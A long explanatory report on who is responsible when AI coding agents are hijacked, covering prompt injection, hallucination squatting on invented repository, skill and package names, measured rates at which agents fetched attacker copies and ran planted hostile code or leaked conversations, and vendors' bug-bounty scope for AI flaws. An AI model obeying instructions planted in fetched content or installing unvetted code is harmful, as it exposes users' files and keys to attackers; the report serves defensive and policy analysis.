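# Who answers for AI agent vulnerabilities caused by model errors and third-party content: vendor responsibility and bug-bounty scope

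## What goes wrong, and who are the parties?

A coding agent is a program that does software work for a person. The user describes a task in ordinary language, and a language model plans the work, edits files and runs commands until it judges the task complete. Such agents spread quickly in 2025. In *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity*, Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026) estimate that 15 to 20% of projects on GitHub, the most widely used site for publishing code, had adopted them to some extent.

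An agent often has the same access to the computer as its user, so anyone who can steer it can read the user's files, copy passwords or install software. Outsiders have two main ways to steer it. The model sometimes makes up the address of something it is fetching, and an attacker may already control that address. The model may also follow instructions that an attacker has planted in text it reads. Neither problem fits well into software companies' established procedures for handling security flaws. Much of the argument over who should answer for the harm is about how agents are built.

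### How a coding agent works

The language model inside an agent takes in text and produces text. It cannot open a file or run a command on its own. The software around it that turns its output into actions is called the *harness*. Anthropic, which supplies both, writes in its product glossary that "Claude Code is the harness; Claude is the model inside it."

Suppose a user types "fix the failing test". The harness sends the model that request with a list of *tools*, which are actions such as reading a file or running a command. The model replies with a request, in a fixed format, to run the test. The harness recognises the format, may ask the user for permission, runs the test, adds the result to the conversation and sends it all back to the model. This repeats until the model replies without requesting a tool. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the same cycle in OpenAI's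 agent, Codex, where the harness appends each tool's output to the same prompt that holds the user's request. This matters a great deal for security because a sentence from a stranger's web page reaches the model in the same stream of text as a sentence the user typed.

What the model's output can do to the machine depends on the harness. Its designers decide which tools exist, what permissions each one has, where commands run and when a human must approve (*Code as Agent Harness*, 2026). The user can usually let a tool run freely, approve it case by case or forbid it. Some agents also let the user add *hooks*, which *YUL* (2026) describes as commands that run at fixed points of the loop and can block an action regardless of the model's output. Some harnesses confine commands to a *sandbox*, an area where the operating system limits access to files and the network. According to *Don't Blame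 the Large Language Model* (2026), Codex has sandboxing for macOS, Linux and Windows, while OpenCode, another agent, has no sandbox and relies on permission checks in its own code. Bolin notes that Codex's sandbox covers only the built-in command tool, and tools from other suppliers have to enforce their own limits.

Human approval protects less than one might expect. Users approve 93% of permission prompts, according to an Anthropic figure reported by Cybersecurity News (2026). Milanov and Khlaaf, researchers at the AI Now Institute, call the problem "prompt fatigue" and doubt that a hurried developer can intervene meaningfully. In the default mode of recent versions of Claude Code, a second model, a classifier, reviews most actions instead of the user. This moves the decision from the user to the vendor's software, which should matter when the user and vendor dispute who allowed a harmful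 command.

### Why a model cannot keep instructions and data apart

*Prompt injection* means placing text in content a model reads so that the model follows an outsider's instructions. The name comes from SQL injection, an older flaw in which a website's database runs text from a web form as a command. Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, so the database never treats the text as a command.

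*Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a December 2025 post by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why the fix for SQL injection does not work for prompt injection. A recruiter might ask a model to score a CV in which the candidate has hidden a line telling the model to approve it. The recruiter's request and the hidden line are both text from which the model predicts the next token, a fragment of a word. Developers can help by labelling the CV as data or training the model to give the recruiter's words priority, but the model still has no inherent distinction to enforce between the two. David C calls such a system an "inherently confusable deputy". In security, a confused deputy is a privileged program that an outsider tricks into using its privileges for the outsider's benefit.

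*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) proves that prompt injection cannot be perfectly prevented in models that represent instructions and data in one shared space without enforced separation. The proof does not rule out prevention in models designed differently. Ordinary processors faced a similar problem and gained memory protection, which keeps received data from running as code. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) treats the equivalent for language models as an open research question.

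Defenses against prompt injection can be very good without being perfect. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported that Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 5 found no successful injection in 129 browser scenarios. On an outside test, attackers succeeded 2.0% of the time after 15 attempts. It is less clear how well these results apply to other products. VentureBeat reported that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, but 17.8% of single attempts succeeded when it controlled a graphical screen without extra safeguards. A clean score in a coding test is also weak evidence that a coding tool is safe. In July 2026, Milanov and Khlaaf got Claude Code, using the later Opus 4.8, to run hostile code, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers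 Warn*. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) calls a full solution unlikely and compares prompt injection to scams aimed at people.

Invented addresses also result from the way models predict plausible text. A *hallucination* is output that a model has made up but states as fact. On GitHub, the full address of a repository (a project's folder of code) includes its owner's account name, which people tend to forget. If a user gives only the project's name, a model may fill in an owner that sounds right. Spira, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Beware of Agentic Botnets*, found made-up addresses in up to 85% of attempts in their repository tests. If nobody holds the invented address, anyone can register it and wait for agents to visit, a practice known as *hallucination squatting* (Spira and colleagues call it HalluSquatting). In the attacks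 they staged, the invented address only led the agent to the attacker's page. The harm came from instructions planted there, so the model had to both invent the address and follow the instructions.

### Three ways hostile content gets in

*Third-party content* is anything an agent reads that neither its user nor its vendor wrote. Most of it is harmless. When it is hostile, responsibility depends heavily on who brought it in.

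Sometimes the agent itself picks the wrong source. Maria asks her agent to download a popular new charting tool and gives only its name. The agent fills in the wrong owner, downloads a criminal's copy and follows the instructions inside it.

Sometimes the user opens a stranger's repository. For example, Tom downloads a job applicant's sample project and asks his agent to check it for security problems. One file contains a note telling the agent to run a program that copies Tom's passwords, and the agent runs it.

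Sometimes a stranger sends text to an agent that is running unattended. For example, a small firm has an agent read and label every bug report that the public files overnight. Someone files a report containing instructions to publish the firm's access keys, and the agent publishes them online before morning.

Tom chose the project, so his agent's vendor can argue that he vouched for it. Claude Code, for instance, asks the user to trust a folder before it loads all of the configuration there. Maria made no such choice, because she asked for the genuine tool and never saw the substitution. At the firm, nobody was present for the agent to ask. The decision that mattered came earlier, when somebody connected an agent holding access keys to a form that anyone can fill in.

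Real incidents do not always fit one category. Schneier on Security's *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks* (2026) describes an experiment with files that websites publish to guide AI models. Among 8,265 of these files, researchers found 120 that pointed to software packages or web domains nobody had registered. They registered a handful and hosted packages there that did nothing except report back. A machine at a Fortune 500 company reported within an hour, and a few dozen others followed. Records of what started each installation showed that coding agents were involved, including Claude and Codex. As in Maria's case, agents installed software from a name that no trustworthy party had vouched for, but here the mistaken name came from a website's author, not the model.

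### Who controls what

The attacker is the wrongdoer in all of these cases but usually cannot be held to account. That leaves four parties who could have prevented the harm.

The *model maker* trains the language model, and that training largely determines how often the model invents an address and how well it resists planted instructions. The *agent vendor* supplies the harness, so it can check an address before fetching from it, run commands in a sandbox or require approval. A *code platform*, such as GitHub, the package registry npm or the skill marketplace ClawHub, lets anyone publish code, packages or *skills* (bundles of instructions and scripts that add an ability to an agent). Platforms set the rules under which strangers can claim a name, and can take down hostile material. Spira and colleagues observe that many platforms have no mechanism for detecting planted instructions in what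 their users publish. The *user*, or the *operator* where an organisation runs the agent unattended, chooses the permission settings, which passwords and keys the agent can reach, and which outsiders' text it will read.

One company can be several of these at once. Microsoft owns GitHub, which is both a code platform and the vendor of the Copilot agent. The Copilot that Spira and colleagues tested ran on an OpenAI model. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each make models and sell agents built on them. Spira and colleagues also tested Cursor's agent with models from Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. Codex lets users connect it to a different model service, so the user may have chosen the model maker.

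### How a bug report travels

A researcher who finds a flaw must then find somewhere to report it. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) distinguishes reporting channels by what they offer. A *bug-bounty programme* pays for reports. A plain *disclosure policy* sets rules for reporting but offers no money, though it may promise recognition and some protection from legal action. Some companies publish only an email address and a few lines of text. Programmes and policies both define a *scope*, the products and kinds of flaw the company accepts reports about.

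In *triage*, the first review after submission, staff try to reproduce the problem and decide whether it is valid, in scope and serious. They then give the report a status. One that recurs in disputes about agents is *closed as informative*, which means that the vendor has read the report but sees no security flaw to reward. That judgement often depends on whether the researcher crossed a *security boundary*, a limit that the system is supposed to stop attackers from crossing, such as a permission check or a sandbox. A researcher who shows only that the model made a mistake within its permissions may receive no reward.

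Many companies rate a flaw's severity with CVSS, a standard score from 0 to 10. According to Cyera, a security company, the score depends partly on whether the attack needs a user to do something, whether damage spreads beyond the flawed component, and how badly the attack affects the system's confidentiality, integrity and availability. CVSS does not estimate how likely anyone is to exploit the flaw. In a bounty programme, higher severity normally means a larger reward.

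Engineers then write a fix, and the flaw may receive a *CVE*, a shared public identifier. Vendors assign many CVEs for their own products, and the CVE Program's *CNA Operational Rules 4.2.0* also list vulnerability databases and bug-bounty providers as participants. NIST (2022), the American standards agency, describes the purpose of a CVE as tying a unique flaw to specific versions of software. The vendor's *advisory* tells users which versions are affected and what to do about it. Firms use CVEs and advisories to find and update vulnerable copies, so a flaw with neither can stay on their machines unnoticed.

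### Why the ordinary rules fit badly

Each step of that process assumes that a flaw behaves the same way every time. An injection that works on one try in six may fail for a triager who tries it twice, and CVSS has no entry for a success rate, only a choice between low and high attack complexity. A model maker can retrain until the attack works on one try in fifty, but somebody still has to decide whether that counts as fixed.

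There is also no faulty line of code to correct. NIST notes that mitigating a CVE typically involves coding changes, whereas a model's behaviour comes from patterns it learned in training. AppSec Santa (2026) compared two attacks from July 2026. One exploited an ordinary flaw in how several agents handled file links, and some vendors had responded with CVEs and fixes. The other was Milanov and Khlaaf's prompt injection, which AppSec Santa expected no patch to close.

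Piao and colleagues describe an opposing school of thought, which holds that the mechanism hardly matters. If a command leaks private data, there is a vulnerability, whether the attacker fooled a database or a language model. As written, the CVE rules lean toward this view. In the We Speak CVE podcast episode *Expected Impact of the CNA Rules 4.0*, members of the programme's board discussed CVE assignment as technology neutral, including for AI. The programme's definition of a vulnerability, as quoted in VulDB's *Vulnerability*, requires an exploitable weakness "in a Product" but not a coding error.

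An agent's failure can involve several products, which makes it hard to say whose product is at fault. In one of Spira and colleagues' tests, a model from xAI supplied a wrong address, Cursor's harness fetched it, and GitHub had let someone register it. A researcher could report this to all three companies, and each could reply that the weakness lies in another's product.

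## How often do invented names lead agents to an attacker's content?

The most direct measurements of how often agents go to a wrong address come from the HalluSquatting study, which Spira and colleagues published in July 2026. They first asked language models alone, without an agent, for the address of a software project. They then gave similar requests to finished coding agents and had three personal assistants install skills. They also registered some of the wrong names and tested whether agents that went there would obey hostile instructions.

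### Why a short name leaves the model guessing

One of the study's test projects, librepods, lets people use Apple's AirPods with other companies' devices. Its owner's account is kavishdevar, but a typical request is just "clone librepods" (download a full copy of the repository). The download command must also include the owner's name, so the model has to supply it. If the harness offers a web search, the model can look up the owner. Otherwise it produces the name that best fits the patterns it learned in training.

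Those patterns are enough for a model to give the correct address of a famous old project, because the full address appears often in its training data. If a project appeared after the training data ended, the model hasn't seen its address. It still produces a well-formed one, since GitHub addresses all look alike, and nothing in the result shows that the owner's name is invented.

Spira and colleagues measured the difference with six models: Google's Gemini 2.5 (two versions), OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. They asked each model 100 times for the command to clone each of 16 repositories. Ten dated from 2025 and were on GitHub's list of trending projects, five dated from 2013 to 2018, and the last, Librepods, was a separate case study.

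The models named the wrong owner in 92.4% of answers about the recent projects and in 0.9% of answers about the old ones. In 53 of the 60 pairings of a model with a recent project, the model never once gave the right owner. Opus 4.5 did best on the recent projects and was still wrong 72.3% of the time. (The study's abstract puts the rate for cloning at up to 85%, which is lower than several figures in its own results.)

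The researchers attribute the gap to training data, noting that the models were right only about projects that predated their training cutoff. Popularity probably explains some of the gap too, since the old projects each had over 180,000 stars (user bookmarks), while the recent ones had at most about 51,000.

An attacker cannot always exploit a wrong owner name, because nobody else can register an account that is already taken. Depending on the model, 34 to 64% of the addresses named an existing account unrelated to the project. In 27% of the 6,000 answers about recent projects, the models gave an address that an attacker could have registered. This rate ranged from 2.8% to 58% across projects.

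### What changes inside a coding agent

A coding agent can do better than the bare model, mainly by searching the web first. In Cursor CLI, the command-line version of Cursor's agent, four Google and OpenAI models searched in 59 to 99% of runs, and their error rates on the recent projects fell to between 1.5 and 8%. Claude Opus 4.5 searched in 73% of runs and gave no wrong addresses. Claude Sonnet 4.5 searched in 31% and was wrong 71.5% of the time, with all of its errors in runs where it had not searched.

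Google's own agent, Gemini CLI, searched in about 15% of runs. It often produced no usable address, but when it did, 82% were wrong. In 26% of all its runs, it gave an address that an attacker could have registered. That rate was zero for three projects and 72% for two others.

The user's wording also affected whether the agent searched. When the researchers told Cursor CLI to "clone" librepods, the Gemini and GPT models searched in at least 94% of runs and Sonnet never did. When they asked it to print the command for cloning the project, Sonnet searched in 80% of runs, Gemini in 10% and GPT in none. Across all the wordings they tried, 93.4% of addresses were right after a search and 0.9% without one. Users have no way of knowing which wording is safe with which model, so it is harder to argue that they should have asked more carefully.

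Two Claude models in the same harness had error rates of zero and 71.5%, so the model matters a great deal, although Spira and colleagues call the application the critical variable. Their comparison of Gemini CLI with Cursor CLI cannot isolate the effect of the harness because it also changed the model, from Gemini 2.5 Flash to Gemini 3 Flash. An agent vendor can require a search before every download, but if it leaves that choice to the model, the model maker's training determines whether the agent searches.

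### One name, 38 of 40 installations

The skill experiments used OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that people run on their own machines and control through messaging apps, and two related products, ZeroClaw and NanoClaw. All three can install skills from ClawHub, a marketplace that gives each skill a readable title and a separate identifier that the install command needs. Users ask for a skill in ordinary words, and the assistant has to turn those words into the identifier.

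The researchers asked OpenClaw for the second most downloaded skill on ClawHub, which had 212,000 installations. They made the request ten times with each of four models, three from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. None of the 40 attempts installed the right skill. In 38 of them, OpenClaw chose the same wrong identifier, which nobody had registered. In the other two, it chose a different existing skill. Anyone who had registered the unclaimed identifier could have intercepted 95% of the requests, with models from both companies affected.

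The researchers trace this error to installation guidance that ClawHub publishes and OpenClaw loads with every install request, not to the age of the training data. The model misread the name, but the guidance appears to have prompted the misreading.

With Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 14 skills, 127 of 140 attempts (91%) ended at an unregistered identifier. This rate doesn't generalize to all of ClawHub, because the researchers chose skills whose names looked prone to this kind of error. They also tried three of those skills on all three assistants, and 85 of 90 attempts ended at an unregistered identifier.

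### From a wrong address to a hostile command

An attack succeeds only if the agent fetches the content at the wrong address and then follows the instructions there, so the overall risk is the fetch rate multiplied by the execution rate. Spira and colleagues measured both. For coding agents, they registered the wrong address that models most often gave for librepods and ran each agent 20 times. For skills, they ran ten trials of each step. The table shows the tests in which the planted instructions were meant to run hostile code on the machine.

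| Agent | Model | Fetched the attacker's copy | Then ran the hostile code | Combined rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini CLI | Gemini 2.5 | 10 of 20 | 4 of 10 | 20% |
| Cursor | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7 of 20 | 5 of 7 | 25% |
| Cursor CLI | Grok Code | 17 of 20 | 6 of 17 | 30% |
| GitHub Copilot Chat | GPT-4.1 | 7 of 20 | 7 of 7 | 35% |
| Cline | KAT-Coder-Pro V1 | 11 of 20 | 9 of 11 | 45% |
| Windsurf | SWE-1.5 | 20 of 20 | 13 of 20 | 65% |
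| OpenClaw | GPT-5.4 Codex | 10 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 40% |
| OpenClaw | Claude Opus 4.6 | 8 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 80% |
| OpenClaw, ZeroClaw, NanoClaw | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 of 10 each | 10 of 10 each | 100% |

For Cline, the study reports the second step as 9 of 20, which matches the combined rate only if the 20 counts all runs, so the table gives 9 of 11. The researchers also tested instructions to misuse the agent's own tools, for example by sending a summary of the conversation to an outside server. Those tests succeeded in 20% of runs with Cursor, 35% with Gemini CLI and 80 to 100% with the skill assistants.

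Gemini CLI and Cline read the downloaded project's introductory file without being asked. Cursor, Windsurf and Copilot Chat usually read it only after the user asked a harmless second question, such as how to run the project. By default, Cline ran Python commands without asking the user for approval. In the skill tests, only GPT-5.4 Codex fully inspected a skill's scripts before running them, and it sometimes refused to run them.

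The samples are so small that the ranking of most of the coding agents means little. A standard 95% interval for 5 successes in 20 runs is about 11 to 47%, and even 10 successes in 10 runs are compatible with a true rate near 72%. All the coding results in the table also concern a single project, and the Gemini CLI figures show how much the risk varies between projects.

The test conditions favoured the attacker in one respect, because the user gave only a name and the attacker already held the wrong address. However, the tests gave the platforms' malware scanners little or nothing to catch, as ClawHub pointed out in its reply to the researchers. The public copies on GitHub and ClawHub were harmless duplicates of the originals, and according to the study's ethics section, the researchers added the hostile instructions only after download, on their own machine. (According to the results section,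 however, the GitHub test briefly placed the instructions in the registered repository.) Spira and colleagues answer that other researchers have got past such scanners with simple techniques, and that one team found 824 malicious skills on ClawHub.

Newer models have since replaced all the models in the study, and as of early December 2026 nobody appears to have published a rerun of the agent experiments. A model with a later training cutoff should know the projects of 2025, but it won't know projects that appeared after its own cutoff. More consistent searching would help with those newer projects. It might help less with skills, where the assistants could consult ClawHub's catalogue and still got most names wrong.

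### The longer record on package names

Researchers had studied the same weakness in software packages before anyone tested it on agents. A package is a bundle of ready-made code that a developer installs with one command from a registry such as npm (for JavaScript) or PyPI (for Python). Hallucination squatting with package names is called *slopsquatting*, a term Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation introduced in April 2025.

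The main early study is *We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen and colleagues, USENIX Security 2025), in which 16 models, all released by mid-2024, wrote 576,000 code samples. Of about 2.23 million package references, 440,445 (19.7%) pointed to packages that did not exist, according to Mynavi News' *AIが「存在しないパッケージ」を推薦、20万種類超を確認 新たな攻撃の入口に* (2026). The average rate was 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open-source models.

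An attacker gains little from a name that a model invents only once. Many invented names recurred, according to Root.cz's *Pětina balíčků nabízených AI neexistuje. Útočníci je vytvoří a doplní malwarem*. When Spracklen and colleagues repeated the same question ten times, 43% of the invented names came back every time and 58% at least twice.

Those models are now outdated, but Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave the same package prompts to five newer ones (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2). The models invented 3.6 to 5.0% of the packages they mentioned. That is far below the old overall average, but the improvement comes from open models catching up, since the best commercial model of 2024 had already reached 3.59%.

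The November 2026 version of the study checks every name against the live registries and no longer counts correct code as errors, such as real packages whose names in code differ from their registry names. This lowered each model's rate by about a fifth. The 2024 figures have not been corrected in the same way, so the comparison may slightly favor the newer models. The prompts had also been public since January 2025, so the models may have been trained on them.

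All five models invented the same 104 names, so an attacker who registered one of them could reach customers of several model makers. Churilov suggests that the models learned the same mistakes from the same public tutorials and documentation. If so, retraining one model would not stop the others from inventing those names.

Besides frontier models, developers use coding models that run on their own computers. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) tested such models and flagged 21.7% of 823 package suggestions as invented. About half of the flagged names exist on PyPI, but an automatic classifier marked them because their descriptions looked suspicious. At least one of these seems to be a legitimate Mozilla package. If we count only names missing from PyPI, the rate is about 11%, still more than double the worst result in Churilov's retest.

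These package studies measured what models write and did not test agents. An agent that checks the registry before installing could do much better.

### A made-up package in 237 repositories

An invented name can also persist after the conversation that produced it. On October 17, 2025, someone added 47 skills written by a language model to a public GitHub repository, apparently without human review. At least two told agents to run react-codeshift, a package that did not exist. Its name combines the names of two real tools, jscodeshift and react-codemod. Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at the security company Aikido, found the name and registered an empty placeholder package under it on January 14, 2026. By then, Eriksen reports in *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, the name had spread to 237 repositories. Most were direct copies of the original. One user had put it into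 more than 30 projects, and someone had translated the skill into Japanese.

React-codeshift got about 74 downloads on its first day, which is normal because automated mirrors and security scanners fetch every new package. Such traffic usually stops after a day, but react-codeshift kept getting one to four downloads a day, which Eriksen attributes to agents following the skills. That inference is reasonable, though a download count does not show who or what made the request. The experiment with unregistered names in websites' files for AI models provides stronger evidence on this point, because the researchers had records of which program started each installation.

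Nobody was harmed, but more parties share responsibility in this case than in a wrong guess about librepods. A model invented the name, a person published it without checking it, and many others copied it. An agent that installed the package would have been following its instructions correctly.

### Attacks outside the laboratory

Several public cases come close, but none yet documents the whole sequence, in which a model invents a name that an attacker already holds and an agent harms its user as a result.

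The largest case is PhantomRaven, a campaign of 126 malicious npm packages that Koi Security uncovered in October 2025. Developers had installed the packages, which stole passwords and access keys, more than 86,000 times. Koi Security says the attacker chose names that language models invent, and that some victims installed the packages on an AI's recommendation, but it does not show a model recommending any of them. Many of the names are shortened forms of real package names, which a person could also type by mistake. Others look like companies' internal package names, a target of older attacks that need no language model.

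The motive for the campaign is also in dispute. In March 2026 Misal and Raj (2026), of the security company Endor Labs, reported 88 more packages from the same campaign. A day later they added that the packages' author was allegedly a known security researcher, but they still class the packages as malware because the code collected far more information than an experiment would need.

Evidence about web addresses has a similar gap. For Unit 42's *Phantom Squatting* (June 2026), researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks asked two models about the websites of 913 brands. The answers contained 2.1 million web addresses, of which 13,229 were confirmed as malicious. In one case, a criminal set up a fake site on a domain that the researchers had flagged 23 days earlier as one that models tend to invent. This shows that criminals do end up holding names that models produce, but not that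 the criminal got the name from a model, since people can also think of a plausible name for a bank's website.

Churilov offers the best estimate of how often someone registers an invented package name. Of 2,282 names that the five models made up in April 2026, someone had registered 25 (roughly 1%) about six months later. At least one of those packages carried malware, and npm removed it. Churilov did not inspect most of the others, which could belong to attackers, defenders or developers who chose the name independently. The list of names that all five models share had accidentally been public for most of that time. People registered those names no more often than the unpublished ones, but the sample was too small to detect anything except a large effect.

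The models also still recommended at least 23 names under which the registries had previously found and removed malware. On npm, 13 of those names now lead to a placeholder that the registry controls, so an agent that follows the recommendation gets nothing harmful.

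## How do AI vendors as a whole treat model errors in their disclosure policies?

A researcher who shows that an agent fetches software from an invented address still needs a vendor whose rules cover the report. Piao and colleagues collected the public disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors and recorded which flaws the vendors accept and which they refuse. They posted the study in September 2025 and published it at the USENIX Security conference in 2026, but their policy data end in August 2025.

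The researchers took product lists in nine categories, including AI code assistants and model providers, from Gartner, a market research firm whose customers use the lists when buying software. They did not rely on marketing because many companies advertise AI without building much of it. They put each company with several products in its most fundamental category, so one that makes both a model and a coding assistant counts as a model provider.

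The researchers looked for each company's policy or security contact on three bounty platforms (HackerOne, Bugcrowd and Huntr), in search engines and on the company's own website. They found one for 168 companies, 48 of which mentioned AI flaws. They split the passages about AI from those 48 companies into 422 short units and labelled each one, for example as a flaw the vendor excludes or a reason for excluding it. Two of the researchers labelled the same 100 units independently and agreed closely (Cohen's kappa of 0.82, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). One of them then labelled the rest.

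### Who has a policy at all

Of the 264 vendors, 96 (36%) had no public channel for reporting a flaw, not even an email address. About 40% paid bug bounties, 16% had a disclosure policy but did not pay, and 21 gave only a contact address. Just 18% mentioned AI flaws anywhere in their rules.

Model providers did better than the rest. Among model providers, 48% mentioned AI flaws and only 8% lacked a disclosure channel, compared with 68% of companies selling data-science and machine-learning platforms. Piao and colleagues suggest that many AI vendors are young firms that put growth ahead of security procedures.

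The study sorts vendors by their posture towards AI flaws and classes 46 as *proactive*. Nine of these, including Google, Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic, encourage reports of AI flaws and explain what they are looking for. Another 29, including Amazon, Apple and Nvidia, add AI products or flaws to their ordinary lists with little explanation. The other eight, which at the time included OpenAI and GitHub, sent reports of AI flaws to an unpaid route such as a web form or a safety mailbox.

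The 115 *silent* vendors have a reporting channel but do not mention AI in their rules. They may still accept reports of AI flaws. Cursor, for example, was in this group but had fixed a flaw that let a prompt injection run arbitrary code through its agent.

Forty-nine of the silent vendors run their programmes on outside platforms. HackerOne and Bugcrowd let reporters choose from categories that include the AI risk list of OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used security guidance. One entry on that list, *LLM09:2025 Misinformation*, counts hallucination as a vulnerability, and its first example scenario is an attacker who registers package names that coding assistants invent. A researcher can therefore file a report under a fitting category without knowing whether the vendor accepts such reports. OWASP has since moved misinformation from ninth to seventh in its 2026 list, according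 to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*.

Some programmes evidently accept reports classed as misinformation. HackerOne (2026) counted 222% more valid AI reports than two years earlier and 455% more in the misinformation category, although a rise that steep can start from a handful of reports.

Piao and colleagues call the last 103 vendors *restrictive*, a misleading label for most of them. Ninety-six are simply the companies with no channel, and only seven explicitly refuse AI reports. Tripadvisor, for example, rules out attacks on its AI systems, while the bank Nubank describes its exclusion of language-model applications as temporary. (The 46 proactive vendors and these seven make 53, five more than the 48 that the study elsewhere counts as mentioning AI flaws.)

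### Which flaws are in scope

The vendors named particular kinds of AI flaw 140 times. The table gives the counts for the kinds that matter most here.

| How vendors described the flaw | In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| A broken security goal, such as access to private data or actions without authorisation | 29 | 3 |
| Model extraction (copying a model by querying it) | 9 | 1 |
| Data poisoning (corrupting what a model learns from) | 6 | 1 |
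| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Jailbreaking (getting a model to break its maker's rules) | 3 | 8 |
| Information disclosure | 7 | 2 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 |

The counts are a safer guide than the study's percentages, which differ between sections for hallucination and harmful output.

Vendors almost always accept a flaw when they define it by the security goal it breaks. None excluded unauthorised access to data or unauthorised actions, which their rules covered before they added AI. They accept flaws in the model itself less consistently and rarely accept hallucinations.

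Prompt injection and jailbreaking can look alike because both get a model to disregard its instructions. But the person who jailbreaks a model is usually its own user, and one reason Google gave for excluding jailbreaks is that they only affect that user's session. In a prompt injection, an outsider attacks someone else. This probably explains much of why prompt injection was accepted in 10 of 14 mentions and jailbreaking in 3 of 11.

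The hallucination figure is harder to interpret because it is based on only seven mentions. The vendors who exclude hallucinations also seem to have been thinking of errors with no security impact. Amazon, for instance, said that such issues may only concern responsible use of AI and have no clear security impact. That is reasonable for a chatbot that gets a date wrong, but an agent that downloads and runs a criminal's program has an obvious security impact. None of the exclusions that Piao and colleagues quote covers an agent fetching content from an address the model invented.

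The wording of a report could therefore strongly affect whether a vendor accepts it. In the HalluSquatting attacks, a model invented an address, obeyed instructions it found there and ran hostile code. A researcher could truthfully describe that as a hallucination, a prompt injection or unauthorised code execution, and vendors most readily accept the last kind of flaw. However, the study coded vendors' written rules, not their triage decisions. A vendor that lists unauthorised actions as in scope can still close a report about an agent because it regards the model's mistake as the real cause.

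Most vendors that pay for AI flaws pay the same rates as for other flaws. Of 33 programmes with public rewards for AI flaws, 20 used the same price bands as for ordinary flaws. Nine paid more for AI flaws than for most ordinary flaws of similar severity, and four paid less. No programme's top reward was higher for AI flaws than for ordinary ones.

### Why vendors refuse

Piao and colleagues also counted the reasons vendors gave for putting AI flaws out of scope:

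- *No demonstrable impact* (eight vendors). Asana excluded bugs with "no measurable security impact".
- *Expected behaviour* (seven vendors). Skyscanner described some issues as acceptable behaviour for a language model.
- *Not reproducible* (five vendors). Meta excluded problems that a tester cannot reproduce consistently.
- *Low risk* (four vendors). GitHub accepted a low risk as the price of a usable product.
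- *Not patchable* (two vendors). OpenAI argued that such issues "cannot be fixed directly".

Not all of these reasons apply equally to coding agents. A researcher can answer the objection about impact by showing that the agent ran malicious code, as Spira and colleagues did.

Reproducibility is a more serious problem. Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* notes that a model's output also depends on its tuning, its initial instructions and the earlier conversation, which makes reports hard to check. Even so, some agent errors recur reliably. OpenClaw picked the same unregistered name in 38 of 40 attempts, so a triager who tried it twice would almost certainly have seen the error. Whether the agent then obeys the planted instructions can vary much more from run to run.

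Model makers have a stronger case than agent vendors for saying that a flaw cannot be patched, because an agent vendor's harness could check an address the model made up before fetching from it.

"Expected behaviour" is the hardest objection for an outside researcher to answer, because the vendor decides which behaviour counts as expected. An agent that downloads a project and follows its setup instructions is usually doing what its user wants. Unless the vendor has promised that the agent will resist hostile instructions, the researcher cannot point to a broken promise.

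### What the public rules leave out

The study covers only what vendors publish. Ten vendors ran private programmes whose rules only invited researchers can see, and vendors may also find and fix AI flaws through internal testing. The study's researchers may have missed some contact addresses, although they note that a bug hunter probably would have too. Gartner's lists cover mainstream products, so the findings may not hold for small firms that add another company's model to a niche product.

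Vendors also rewrite their rules often. Tripadvisor's December 2018 exclusion is the earliest AI-related change the researchers found, and 70% of the AI mentions date from 2023 and 2024. At least 20 companies changed their AI rules in 2024, and more than 15 did so in the first eight months of 2025.

Some of the study's classifications are already out of date. OpenAI, which it lists among the vendors with an unpaid route, now pays for certain safety flaws in agents such as Codex, according to DIGIT. Adobe has updated its policy to clarify how researchers can test prompt injection and model behaviour. HackerOne counted 1,121 customer programmes with AI in scope in 2025, 270% more than a year earlier, but many of those customers do not build AI products, so the figure isn't comparable with the study's 48 vendors.

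### Do AI flaws need rules of their own?

Piao and colleagues offer two readings of their findings, one of which is that AI flaws fit the rules vendors already have, since the damage matters more than the technique. The counts suggest that vendors agree when a policy describes a flaw by the damage it does. Most paying programmes use ordinary price bands, which also supports this reading.

In this view, the public now expects products to prevent more harm. Nobody expects a spell-checker to refuse to correct an abusive letter, but many people expect a language model to refuse to write one. The paper also reports that 82% of vendors have no specific rules for AI flaws, and interprets this as a sign that most vendors see no need for them. That is weak evidence, since 96 of those vendors have no reporting channel at all.

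The other reading is that AI flaws need new rules. Some vendors already send AI reports to a separate mailbox, where acting on them may take a data scientist who retrains models instead of an engineer who edits code. OpenAI argued that flaws in its models did not suit a bounty programme because they are not isolated problems that can be fixed directly. Google wrote that abuse risks are often "inherent to product features". Piao and colleagues conclude that some vendors are selling products they admit they can never fully fix. They also raise the possibility that safeguards will improve with attention, which they see behind Anthropic's decision to pay for ways around them.

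Both readings can be right about different stages of a report. Existing rules are enough to decide whether a vendor should accept a report, but they help much less in deciding whether a flaw counts as fixed once retraining has made it rarer.

### When the flaw is in someone else's model

Many AI products run on another company's model, so a problem reported in an application may come from a model that the application's vendor does not control. Researchers may not know which model is involved. Piao and colleagues recommend that application vendors either accept reports and forward those about the model to its maker, or name the models they use and direct researchers to the relevant disclosure policy.

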